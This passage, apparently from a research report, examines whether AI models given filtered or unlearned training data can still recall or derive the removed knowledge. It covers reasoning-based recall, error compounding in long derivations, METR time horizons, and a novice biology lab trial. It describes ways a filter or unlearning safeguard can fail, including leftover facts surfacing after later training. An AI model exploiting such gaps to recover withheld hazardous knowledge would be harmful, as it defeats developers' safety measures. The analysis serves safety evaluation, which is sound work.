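
A fact counts as encoded if g(q) exceeds 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks with the article, and as known if g(q) exceeds 0.5 on all four questions without the article. A fact can therefore be encoded but not known, or known only when the model reasons.

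Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models. The strongest, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts without reasoning, and 11 or 12% with it. The leading models could recall 10 to 20% of the facts only by reasoning.

The researchers then compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages, which they call rare, with facts from the most-viewed fifth. These are the results for Gemini-3-Pro, where every row after the first counts only encoded facts:

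| | Rare facts | Popular facts |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Known without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Gain from reasoning | 20.1 points | 11.3 points |
| Known with or without reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% |

Reasoning added more for rare facts than for popular ones because the model was more likely to have encoded a rare fact without being able to recall it directly. But reasoning brought back a smaller share of such facts when they were rare, about 55% compared with about 73% for popular ones.

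Models also had more trouble when a question reversed the order in which the article gave the information, for example by asking for the band instead of the bassist. Reasoning raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones. When given four options, however, models did about as well or better on reversed questions, so they could recognise answers they couldn't produce. A multiple-choice benchmark such as WMDP might likewise detect stored knowledge that a model wouldn't produce in answer to an open question.

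### Recall or inference?

The models trained to reason gave the right answer more consistently across their eight attempts when they reasoned. This suggests that reasoning improved their recall rather than just making their answers more varied. More variety would make at least one answer more likely to be right by luck, but it shouldn't make the models more consistent.

The Gemma 3 models were not trained to reason and did so only because they were prompted to. They were more likely to get at least one answer right but less likely to be right every time. The benefit to recall may therefore depend on that training, though these models also differ from the others in size and training data.

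The other possibility is that the models inferred the answers. For example, a model might recall that Oasis formed in Manchester and that a Manchester club called the Boardwalk hosted new bands, then guess that Oasis first played there. In the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, but only 5 to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This gap should have been smaller if the models had mostly been inferring answers.

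Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't rule out inference. A model that never stored a fact about an obscure band may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. The benchmark also leaves out easily guessed answers, so most of its facts are close to arbitrary in the sense of the previous section. The low recovery rate for facts the models had not encoded is therefore weak evidence about whether models can infer determined facts, such as the orbital period of Ceres.

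### Training models to recall better

Most training for reasoning uses mathematics and programming, and may not teach a model the best way to recall the facts it stores. Ma and Hewitt (2026) found in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt slightly improved factual recall in four models that already reasoned by default. The score of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 60.1% to 61.2% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The same instruction did not reliably help with mathematics.

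They then trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. They tested it on separate questions from TriviaQA and on other sets. These scores count an answer as right if it contains the correct name or phrase:

| Question set | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 27.6% |
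| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.1% |

The SimpleQA gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Under stricter marking that required an exact match, the TriviaQA score rose from 36.5% to 63.6%, but much of that rise probably came from learning to give short answers in the expected form.

After training, the traces were slightly longer but not visibly better reasoned. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model mentioned Rabindranath Tagore and then answered "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model wrote "Rudyard Kipling" immediately. Ma and Hewitt point out that the right reasoning for recall is whatever brings the fact back, and that a person may not recognise it as reasoning.

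The training may improve recall even without a reasoning trace. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models to answer factual questions directly, again rewarding correct answers. They removed test questions about any fact that appeared in the training questions. Accuracy rose by about 27% on average relative to the starting scores. On Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 30% to 46%.

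Yang and colleagues also looked at the Natural Questions items that each original model had failed in all 128 attempts. After training, the models answered 6 to 13% of these correctly, although the training had not covered those facts. The researchers conclude that the models had stored some of the answers too weakly to produce them before training. Some of the correct answers could also be better guesses. Either way, 128 failures don't prove that a fact is absent from the weights.

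Neither study used unlearned or filtered models. If the effect carries over to such models, a developer who removes knowledge from a model and then trains it to answer unrelated questions could make leftover facts easier for the model to recall. A test done before that training could miss those facts.

### After unlearning, a complete filter and a partial one

Unlearning may leave a fact in a model but stop the model from recalling it when it answers directly. For example, a model that has unlearned Andean cookery might fail to recall that freeze-dried potato is called "chuño". If it reasons first, it might write about the high plateau's freezing nights and the dried meat called ch'arki, and then recall the name. This would work less well if unlearning had also damaged those related facts, as it often did in the experiments on family relationships.

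If a filter removed every mention of chuño, the model never stored the name, so related facts can't help it recall the name. The model could still guess it, so a single correct answer doesn't prove that the filter missed a mention.

A partial filter is harder to assess. If it removes the cookbooks but misses a few travel diaries that mention chuño, the model may store the name weakly and fail to produce it when asked directly. The filter would then seem to have worked in a test without reasoning. Such leftover facts resemble the rare facts on which Gemini-3-Pro gained more from reasoning.

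There are reasons to doubt this inference. Calderon and colleagues measured a fact's rarity by page views, but a page with few views may still have appeared many times in the training text. A fact left in two or three diaries could be much rarer in that text, and the model might not store it at all. The filter would also have removed most other texts on Andean food, leaving fewer related facts to help the model recall the name. Researchers could test the inference by training models on filtered text with a known number of leftover mentions and comparing their answers with reasoning on and off.

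## How errors build up in long derivations

If a filter has removed every copy of a fact, a model can't recall it and has to derive it, and any step can go wrong. Suppose a filter removed all tables of the future positions of Ceres, but left its present position and velocity and the law of gravity. A model could calculate where Ceres will be in 100 days by working forward one day at a time. Each day's calculation starts from the previous day's result, so an error on day 12 makes every later position wrong.

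### A constant chance of error

The simplest formula for this problem assumes that every step has the same chance e of going wrong, that mistakes are independent of each other, and that the model never corrects one. The chance that all n steps are right is then

(1 − e)^n

If 1% of steps go wrong, the model gets through all 100 days without a mistake 37% of the time. If only 0.1% go wrong, it succeeds 90% of the time.

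| Error rate per step | 5 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.95% | 99% | 90% |

A derivation's chance of success depends mainly on the error rate per step (e) multiplied by the number of steps (n). *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that this chance is never higher than exp(−en), which is about 37% when en is 1. Short derivations are fairly reliable. Working out the boiling point of water in La Paz takes about five steps, so a model that gets 1% of steps wrong would still reach it 95% of the time.

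Checking can make a long derivation much more reliable. The total energy of Ceres in its orbit should stay the same, so the model can recompute the energy after each step and redo the step if the number has changed. If this check catches nine slips in ten and the model corrects each one it catches, the error rate falls from 1% to

0.01 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.001

The chance of getting through 100 days rises from 37% to 90%.

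The check also has to leave correct steps unchanged. If it led the model to replace even one correct step in 200 with a wrong one, the error rate would be about 0.6% and the chance of success only 55%.

### The argument that language models are doomed

In March 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun used this formula to argue that language models are "doomed" because they write one token after another. If each token has some chance of taking the answer off course, a long enough answer is almost certain to be wrong. PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* quotes the formula from his slides, along with its condition, "assuming independence of errors". LeCun himself called that a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

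Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is right, so the dispute is about whether real errors are independent and impossible to recover from. Reasoning models provide good evidence that they are not. On *HyperLogic* (2026), a set of hard logic problems in Chinese, Claude Opus 5 was one of the two most accurate models tested, with a median reasoning trace of about 16,000 tokens. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of ruining the answer, a trace that long would end correctly about once in ten million attempts.

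*Faith and Fate* (2023) raised a related concern that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are limited in solving problems that combine many steps. Both arguments came before developers began training models to write long reasoning traces, so they are now useful mainly for the questions they raised.

### Some steps are riskier than others

The number of steps alone is a poor guide to difficulty. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) gave 16 open models chains of simple inferences about random symbols, of the form "A is true, and if A then B, so B is true". Most models had perfect or near-perfect accuracy up to 64 steps, and several were still perfect at 128. Some models trained to reason did worse than ordinary ones. For example, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 85% at 128 steps.

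*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) got a very different result with problems written in Prolog, a programming language for logic. Eight models had to decide whether a statement followed from a set of facts and rules, and their accuracy fell towards chance when the proof was more than ten steps deep. As proofs got deeper, the models increasingly answered that the statement couldn't be proved, sometimes on the grounds that a fact was missing when it had been provided. A filtered model that failed in this way would seem to lack a premise when it had only failed to complete the derivation. The study capped most models' answers at 64,000 tokens, and a higher limit might have helped.

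Different kinds of steps can also fail at very different rates within one task. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process 400 records in a ledger with its reasoning switched off. For each record, the model had to update a running count, add two numbers and say whether the record's code had appeared before. It never got the count wrong in 20 runs (8,000 steps), but in the second half of the task it missed 20 of the 80 codes that had last appeared 150 records earlier. A derivation that needs a result from far back in the trace may therefore be more error-prone than an equally long one in which each step uses only the previous result.

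If steps get harder as a derivation goes on, the average error rate at the start understates the rate later. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes that the error rate rises linearly with the number of steps because the model has more trouble keeping track of its earlier text. For example, if the rate for Ceres began near 0.1% and rose steadily to 1.1% on day 100, the chance of a faultless calculation would be 54%, compared with 90% at a constant 0.1%.

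### Models misled by their own mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time.

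The models still failed quickly when they had to answer without reasoning. Qwen3-32B lasted longest, but fewer than half of its runs were free of mistakes after 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result, but the first turn was nearly perfect, so the models were making more mistakes as the task went on.

One possible cause was the length of the conversation. To test this, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were still almost perfect when the history was all correct, but they made more errors when the history contained more. The researchers call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that it comes from training models to predict likely text, since a list that already contains mistakes is likely to continue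 with more.

Self-conditioning didn't lessen in larger models, but it disappeared in the Qwen3 models when their reasoning was on. Their accuracy on turn 100 was about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their traces didn't refer back to those answers. This is only partly reassuring for a long derivation, because the planted mistakes were in earlier turns of a conversation. A model calculating the path of Ceres would make its mistakes inside the trace it was still writing, and would have to build on them.

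Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Even very large models could add no more than six without reasoning, while GPT-5 could add 2,176 with reasoning. The last column shows the error rate per step that would produce each result if the simple formula held.

| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
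| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.010% |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.052% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.058% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

These models came out in 2025, so current ones can do at least this well. But the numbers can be added in any order, which makes the task easier than following an orbit, so the researchers also tested the models on multiplying a chain of small matrices, where the order matters. The models needed to reason here too, and without reasoning they couldn't multiply even two matrices.

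In a follow-up to this work, Serval introduced a single error at around step 100 of the ledger task by replacing the model's running count with a number that was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it on its own. When he added a reminder of the true count before each later record, the model returned to the right number within one or two steps in every run.

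Removing the mistake from the record may not be enough if its consequences remain. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) studies this problem in agents, models that carry out tasks by using software. An agent that deleted the wrong file, for instance, needs to know that it did. Similarly, correcting the mistake on day 12 of the Ceres calculation doesn't help unless the model also recalculates the 88 days that follow.

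### What correlated errors do to the formula

A long derivation can be more likely to succeed than the formula predicts if mistakes cluster in the same attempts. Suppose 1% of all steps are wrong, but the mistakes all fall in the one attempt in ten where the model misread the problem at the start. The other nine attempts are correct, so the success rate over 100 steps is 90% instead of 37%.

Self-conditioning is a different kind of correlation, because the first mistake causes the others. It makes recovery less likely but doesn't change the chance of a faultless derivation, which depends only on how often a model makes a mistake when every earlier step is right.

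Agents' success rates on longer tasks can fall faster or more slowly than they would if errors were independent. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) analysed 23,392 attempts at tasks of four lengths by ten models. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks. If errors were independent, it would have completed 0.758⁴, or 33%, of tasks about four times as long, but it completed 22.2%. The study attributes such gaps to agents that persist in a mistake instead of recovering. Averaged over all ten models, though, the success rate was 50.5% on long tasks and 52.1% on very long ones, whereas independent errors would have made it keep falling.

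### Rechecking and voting

A reasoning model can go back and correct a step, which the simple formula rules out. But the model usually has to find the mistake without help, using the same knowledge and skills that led to it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that self-correction without outside feedback doesn't reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse. It also describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes, which are harder for them to find by rechecking.

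Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the running total on every turn. This helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text filled their limited context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking. In *HyperLogic*, GLM-5.3 repeatedly verified its work and wrote out complete answers several times. Its median trace was more than twice as long as those of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were both more accurate.

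Voting works differently, and it can be very effective against random slips. If the model has a 37% chance of calculating Ceres's position without a slip, about 18 of 50 attempts should reach the right position. The other 32 slip in different places and reach different wrong positions, so the right position gets the most votes even though most attempts are wrong.

But voting can't remove a mistake that the attempts share, such as a wrong value for the mass of the Sun. The energy check would not catch that wrong value either, because a calculation that uses it throughout still gives a constant energy.

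Models from different companies can share such mistakes too. *SciCode-Verified* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on scientific programming, and examined 31 problems that at least two of the three models solved only when the prompt included background material. In one, the question specified an unusual form of an equation, but all three models used the textbook form instead, so a vote among them would not have corrected the error. In another, they used the wrong value for the momentum that light transfers when it bounces straight back.

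A filter may make this kind of mistake more common. If it removes the texts that explain when a textbook equation doesn't hold, the model could misapply the equation in every attempt, and the agreement between attempts would look like confirmation.

Even without a shared false belief, voting may help less than expected. Sinha and colleagues took a vote among Gemma 3 12B's answers for each running total, using about as much text as a reasoning trace would. Voting improved results only slightly, much less than reasoning did. They note that voting does much better in mathematics. One possible explanation is that all the answers on a given turn followed the same earlier mistakes.

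### Where derivations in physics go wrong

Physics problems are closer to the derivations that a filtered model would need, because the model has to choose the equations as well as apply them. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) tested models on quantum field theory, the mathematics of subatomic particles. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 98.7%. Weaker models mostly failed by applying the wrong physics. Strong models usually chose the right physics, and when they failed, they had often miscalculated, answered a slightly different question or given a familiar textbook result instead of the one required.

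A mistake in the choice of equation tends to come early. *PhysElite* (2026) marked each step of models' solutions to olympiad problems and found that Claude Opus 4.6 first lost marks at step 2.48 on average, and weaker open models at around step 1.4. These figures suggest that many attempts failed near the beginning, rather than through small slips building up over a long calculation. But losing some marks on a step didn't always decide the outcome. Grok 4.2 first lost marks at about the same point as Claude Opus 4.6, yet it solved roughly 30% more problems completely.

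Counts of mistakes in physics need some caution because the answer key can also be wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts review answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong. Flaws in the benchmarks accounted for 63% of the cases the experts reviewed.

### METR's time horizons and Ord's half-life

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has measured how success falls with length on more realistic tasks. Its original set had 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. METR records how long people take to do each task, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the agents' success rates to the human times. The *50% horizon* is the human time at which an agent's predicted success rate is 50%. The *80% horizon* is the shorter time at which the predicted rate is 80%.

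Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time. This is the simple error formula with minutes in place of steps. An agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive element. If it has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, it has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour one. The ratio between the two horizons would be the same for every agent:

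80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

Claude Opus 4.5 fits a constant failure rate much less well. METR originally estimated its time horizon at 27 minutes for 80% success and 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success, a ratio of 0.09. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes. So the agent failed at short tasks more often than its success on long ones would suggest.

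The ratio for a single model is uncertain. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites figures that METR published in March 2026 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, of about 20 and 55 minutes on the same set of tasks. Their ratio is 0.36, which is above Ord's prediction of 0.32, while the earlier ratio of 0.25 was below it. But the ratio for Opus 4.5 would have to more than triple to reach 0.32.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate. He now preferred a curve with an extra parameter, k:

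chance of success on a task of length t = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the time scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as tasks get longer. Estimates of k for AI agents cluster around 0.6, and the estimate for people is 0.37. A value of 0.6 predicts a ratio of 0.15, or an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is still longer than the measured 27 minutes. This puzzled Ord, who suggested that there may be too little data on any one model.

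A falling curve could mean that agents become more reliable as they work, perhaps because those that get through the first steps have understood the task. It could also come from differences between tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on 30% of tasks and 10 hours on the rest. Its average success rate over all tasks would be 80% at 27 minutes and 50% at 4 hours 49 minutes, almost exactly what METR measured. The agent's failure rate within each task never changes, but the longer tasks it completes are the ones it's good at.

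*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curves can't distinguish between these explanations, and uses repeated runs to tell them apart. If an agent's failure rate is constant within a task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. If the rate falls during a task, succeeding twice is less likely, because the agent has to get through the risky first minutes twice.

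Zhao found no evidence that failure rates fall as a task goes on. The results suggest that the rates rise for the five leading models in METR's older data. But in the newer data, this result disappeared when the analysis used only tasks that people had been timed on. The method also assumes that human time measures difficulty in the same way for short and long tasks, which can't be confirmed from the data.

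Zhao cites more direct evidence that tasks differ. Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's repeated runs at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, whereas independent runs would agree about 60% of the time. An average success rate of 50% may therefore combine some tasks that an agent nearly always completes with others that it nearly always fails. If derivations are similar, a model's average success rate is weak evidence of whether it can derive a particular filtered fact, and repeating a failed derivation may not help much.

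### Why software tasks may flatter unaided derivation

An agent writing software can correct its code when the program crashes, prints an error message or fails a test. When measuring horizons, METR counts a task as a success even if the agent made mistakes, as long as it recovered from them. Ord also points out that all of METR's tasks can be scored automatically, and that reinforcement learning does best on this kind of work.

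Agents recover from many mistakes when they can see the results. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using websites and desktop programs, and found that the agents recovered from 725 of them without help. In one case, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed on the next step and soon returned to the airline's page.

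A model deriving a fact from memory gets no feedback on its mistakes. If it uses the wrong mass for the Sun, the calculation still gives a plausible position for Ceres. Only an observation, or in other sciences an experiment, would show that the answer is wrong. A time horizon of several hours on software tasks is therefore no evidence that a model can carry out several hours of derivation without feedback.

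The comparison can also mislead in the other direction, because human time is a poor measure of some derivations. Ord notes that models can quickly do some routine mathematics that would take a person extremely long. The person using a filtered model can also give it tools. In *PHYRD* (2026), a test based on research in theoretical physics, GPT-5.6 Sol got 21 parts of the discovery problems wrong without tools and 12 with them. Calculation errors fell from nine to two, while conceptual errors rose from two to four. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense. A program can calculate the path of Ceres over 100 days without an arithmetic error, but the predicted position will still be wrong if the model gives it the wrong equation.

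## What experiments supply that reasoning alone does not

A model can reason correctly and still not find a missing fact, because the facts it has may fit several answers. Suppose a filter removed every recipe for baking at high altitude. The model could still work out from physics that gas bubbles in cake batter expand more there and water evaporates faster, so a sponge cake needs less baking powder and more liquid than at sea level. But the right amounts depend on the flour, the tin and the oven, so somebody would have to bake test cakes to find them.

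### Counting the candidates

Suppose physics leaves six choices open, such as the amount of baking powder and the oven temperature, with four plausible settings for each. If only one combination makes a good cake, the number of candidate recipes is

4⁶ = 4,096

and the missing information is log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits. A test with a yes-or-no result provides at most one bit. A baker who wants to be sure of finding the right recipe, whichever it is, therefore needs at least 12 tests.

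Twelve tests are enough only if each one rules out half of the remaining recipes. If the baker learns only whether the whole cake is good, each bad cake rules out just one recipe, so trying recipes in random order would take about 2,048 cakes on average. If the baker could test each choice separately, for example by tasting whether the amount of sugar was right even when everything else was wrong, each choice would take at most three tests, and all six would take at most 18.

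Reasoning can make some recipes more likely than others before anyone bakes. Suppose a model picks the right setting 70% of the time for each choice, independently of the others, and the three remaining settings are equally likely when it is wrong. The chance that it gets all six right is

0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12

That is nearly 500 times better than a random guess, but the cake still fails 88% of the time. The model's knowledge has reduced the uncertainty from 12 bits to about 8. If the retained knowledge allows at most 70%, longer reasoning, rechecking and voting can't improve on that.

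The model is more useful to a baker who can test its suggestions. This table shows the chance of finding the right recipe within a given number of cakes if the baker tries recipes in random order or starts with those the model ranks as most likely.

| Cakes baked | Random order | Model's order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 12% |
| 19 | 0.5% | 42% |
| 53 | 1.3% | 50% |
| 384 | 9% | 82% |

The model's reasoning cuts the number of cakes needed for an even chance from 2,048 to 53. A computer simulation of the oven could replace some of those cakes, to the extent that its physics is accurate. Real baking also tolerates more variation in the recipe than the example does. If 16 of the 4,096 recipes were good enough, the baker would need only 8 bits of information to find one, even without the model's help.

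### Abduction and the "jump"

Experiments also produce unexpected results, which someone then has to explain. In the Google DeepMind position paper *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models can't come up with the explanation when it requires a new basic principle.

Following the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, he divides reasoning into three kinds. Deduction applies a rule to a case, as when someone calculates the boiling point of water in La Paz. Induction goes from many cases to a rule, as when a climber boils water on 20 mountains and notices that the boiling point falls with height. Abduction starts from a surprising result and proposes an explanation. For example, a cook in La Paz whose potatoes are still hard after the usual time might guess that boiling water is less hot there than at sea level.

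According to Zahavy, language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but these two kinds of reasoning were not enough for Einstein to produce general relativity. When he began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity agreed with almost every measurement. The one known anomaly was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Einstein also could not have deduced his new principles, because they were the premises from which he deduced the rest of the theory.

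Einstein imagined what an observer would feel while falling freely, or inside a lift accelerating through space, and concluded that the observer could not tell acceleration from gravity. Zahavy argues that a model trained on text can't do this because it has no physical experience. He suggests giving models simulated worlds in which they can act and see what happens.

Zahavy also makes two concessions that matter more for filtering than his main claim. He accepts that a model that started from Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that he also accepts that models can choose the most plausible of several known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. A filter leaves the general principles of physics and chemistry in place, so most derivations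 of a filtered fact would need only these two abilities. Even if Zahavy is right, the limit he describes would only stop a model from working out filtered knowledge that requires a new basic principle.

### Replies to the argument

Several replies dispute that abduction needs physical experience. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, use the example of Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation in fixed amounts. In their account, he got there by responding to a mathematical failure of classical physics, not by imagining a bodily sensation. Classical physics predicted that a hot object would radiate infinite energy. They still think language models can't make such a leap, because being wrong has no physical consequences for a model and so nothing forces it to give up a rule.

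Their example understates the role of measurement. Planck found his formula in October 1900, just after Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum had measured long-wavelength radiation and shown that the existing formula was wrong. He introduced the fixed amounts of energy weeks later, to explain why his formula worked.

Balani and Panda also describe a reply by Zheng-Xin, who points out that the physicist Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction from special relativity and quantum theory. This suggests that a discovery not originally made by deduction may later be deducible from other knowledge. However, Feynman already knew which equations he was trying to reach, while a model trained on data that excluded them would not.

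In *Abduction Without a Body?*, Farmer (2026) argues that a good diagram can play the role that Zahavy assigns to physical experience. He describes a model that looked at a figure about gravitational waves, proposed that the figure's mathematics was equivalent to a method astronomers use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies, and then verified the match. Farmer presents the case as a single counterexample to the claim that machines can never do this, and doesn't claim that current models are creative scientists in general.

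The best experimental evidence comes from *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026), which gave models part of a small mathematical structure and asked them to fill in the rest. With no further conditions, GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the standard completion in 106 of 108 answers. When the researchers added conditions that only one nonstandard completion satisfied, the models found it in 159 of 162 attempts. So these models could construct a different answer when their usual one was ruled out.

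Two older models that answer without a reasoning trace, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, broke at least one condition in almost every attempt. Even the successful models had an advantage over Einstein, because the researchers gave them the conditions the answer had to meet, while Einstein had to find those himself.

Shi and colleagues also give a small example of a problem that can't be solved by reasoning alone. A hidden set contains one known element. An operation on the set leaves that element in place, moves at least one other, and undoes itself when repeated. If the set has at most three elements, it must consist of the known element and a pair that the operation swaps. If it may have four, it could also contain a fourth element that stays in place. Both answers satisfy every condition, so only a further observation can show which is true.

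*Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, 2026), a survey of research on abduction in language models, separates generating explanations from selecting among them. Experiments are most useful for selecting. A model that is good at generating explanations may need more experiments, because it produces more candidates to rule out.

### Do models learn from laboratory results?

An experiment helps a model only if the model uses the result. Researchers can test this by shuffling the results, so that the model sees each experiment paired with the outcome of a different one. If the model still chooses its next experiments just as well, it wasn't learning much from the real outcomes.

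*LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025) shuffled the results given to models that were choosing genetics experiments. The models' performance stayed nearly the same or improved slightly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well with shuffled results as with real ones. The models were apparently relying on what they had learned about genes in pretraining.

More recent evidence is more favourable to the models. In *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026), models searched in rounds for genes that affect a property of cells. After each round they learned which of their choices were "hits" and used this to choose the next set. Every language model tested did worse when the researchers withheld this information. The paper also cites earlier work by Wainrib and colleagues, who found that sufficiently capable models benefit substantially from experimental feedback. Models may therefore have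 become better at using such feedback since the 2025 study, though the tasks also differed.

AssayFormer, a smaller model trained to adapt to results, improved much more with feedback than the language models did. Without feedback it did relatively poorly, because it started with less knowledge. The best system in the study used a language model for the early rounds, when there were few results to learn from and its general knowledge was most useful, and AssayFormer for the later ones.

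*FGSS-BO* (2026) found no clear effect of shuffling experimental results in a system that used a language model to improve the conditions for growing retinal cells. True results gave a slightly better final outcome, by 0.0275 on the study's scale, but the 95% interval ran from −0.023 to 0.085. This is weak evidence that feedback doesn't matter, because the study had only six pairs of runs and the researchers shuffled the results for one part of the system while other parts still received the true ones.

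These studies suggest that a filter could make a model worse at choosing experiments. A model that does well with shuffled results is using prior knowledge of the subject, and a filter would remove much of that knowledge. The filtered model would have to learn more from the experiments, and language models have been weaker at that.

Automated laboratories, in which robots run the experiments that a program chooses, could partly compensate for this by making tests cheap. For experiments on proteins, *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) compares methods at limits of 384 to 672 measurements. With 384 tests, the model in the cake example would find the right recipe 82% of the time by working down its original list, without learning from its failures. A good result from an automated laboratory is therefore weak evidence that the model can learn from experiments,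 unless researchers compare it with the same number of tests using shuffled results or a simpler search method.

In mathematics and programming, a verifier can return a result within seconds, so a model may be able to run hundreds of tests while it answers a single question. Testing a cake recipe takes longer and requires someone who knows how to bake.

### A randomised trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help people with little laboratory experience do practical work. They randomly assigned 77 of 153 participants to use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that together modelled a virology workflow.

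The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, but because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with models greatly lowering or greatly raising the success rate.

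The researchers planned the trial expecting many more people to succeed, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They calculated that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, but the interval ranges from a reduction of about a quarter to more than two and a half times the original rate.

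In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, although this difference could be due to chance. When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Models seem to have helped people start tasks and get further, even if they rarely helped them finish the whole sequence.

Hong and colleagues chose models that scored high on written tests of laboratory knowledge, yet few novices completed the tasks. This shows that such scores poorly predict what a novice can do in the lab. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Some skills may also be easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

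The trial shows that access to written facts often isn't enough. Participants could attempt each task as many times as they liked, so they also had experimental results to learn from, but most still didn't finish. The trial doesn't test whether a filtered model could derive missing facts, because the models were unfiltered and everyone could search the internet. If a filtered model did derive the same facts, a novice using them would face the same practical difficulties and would also have to find out which of the derived facts were wrong.

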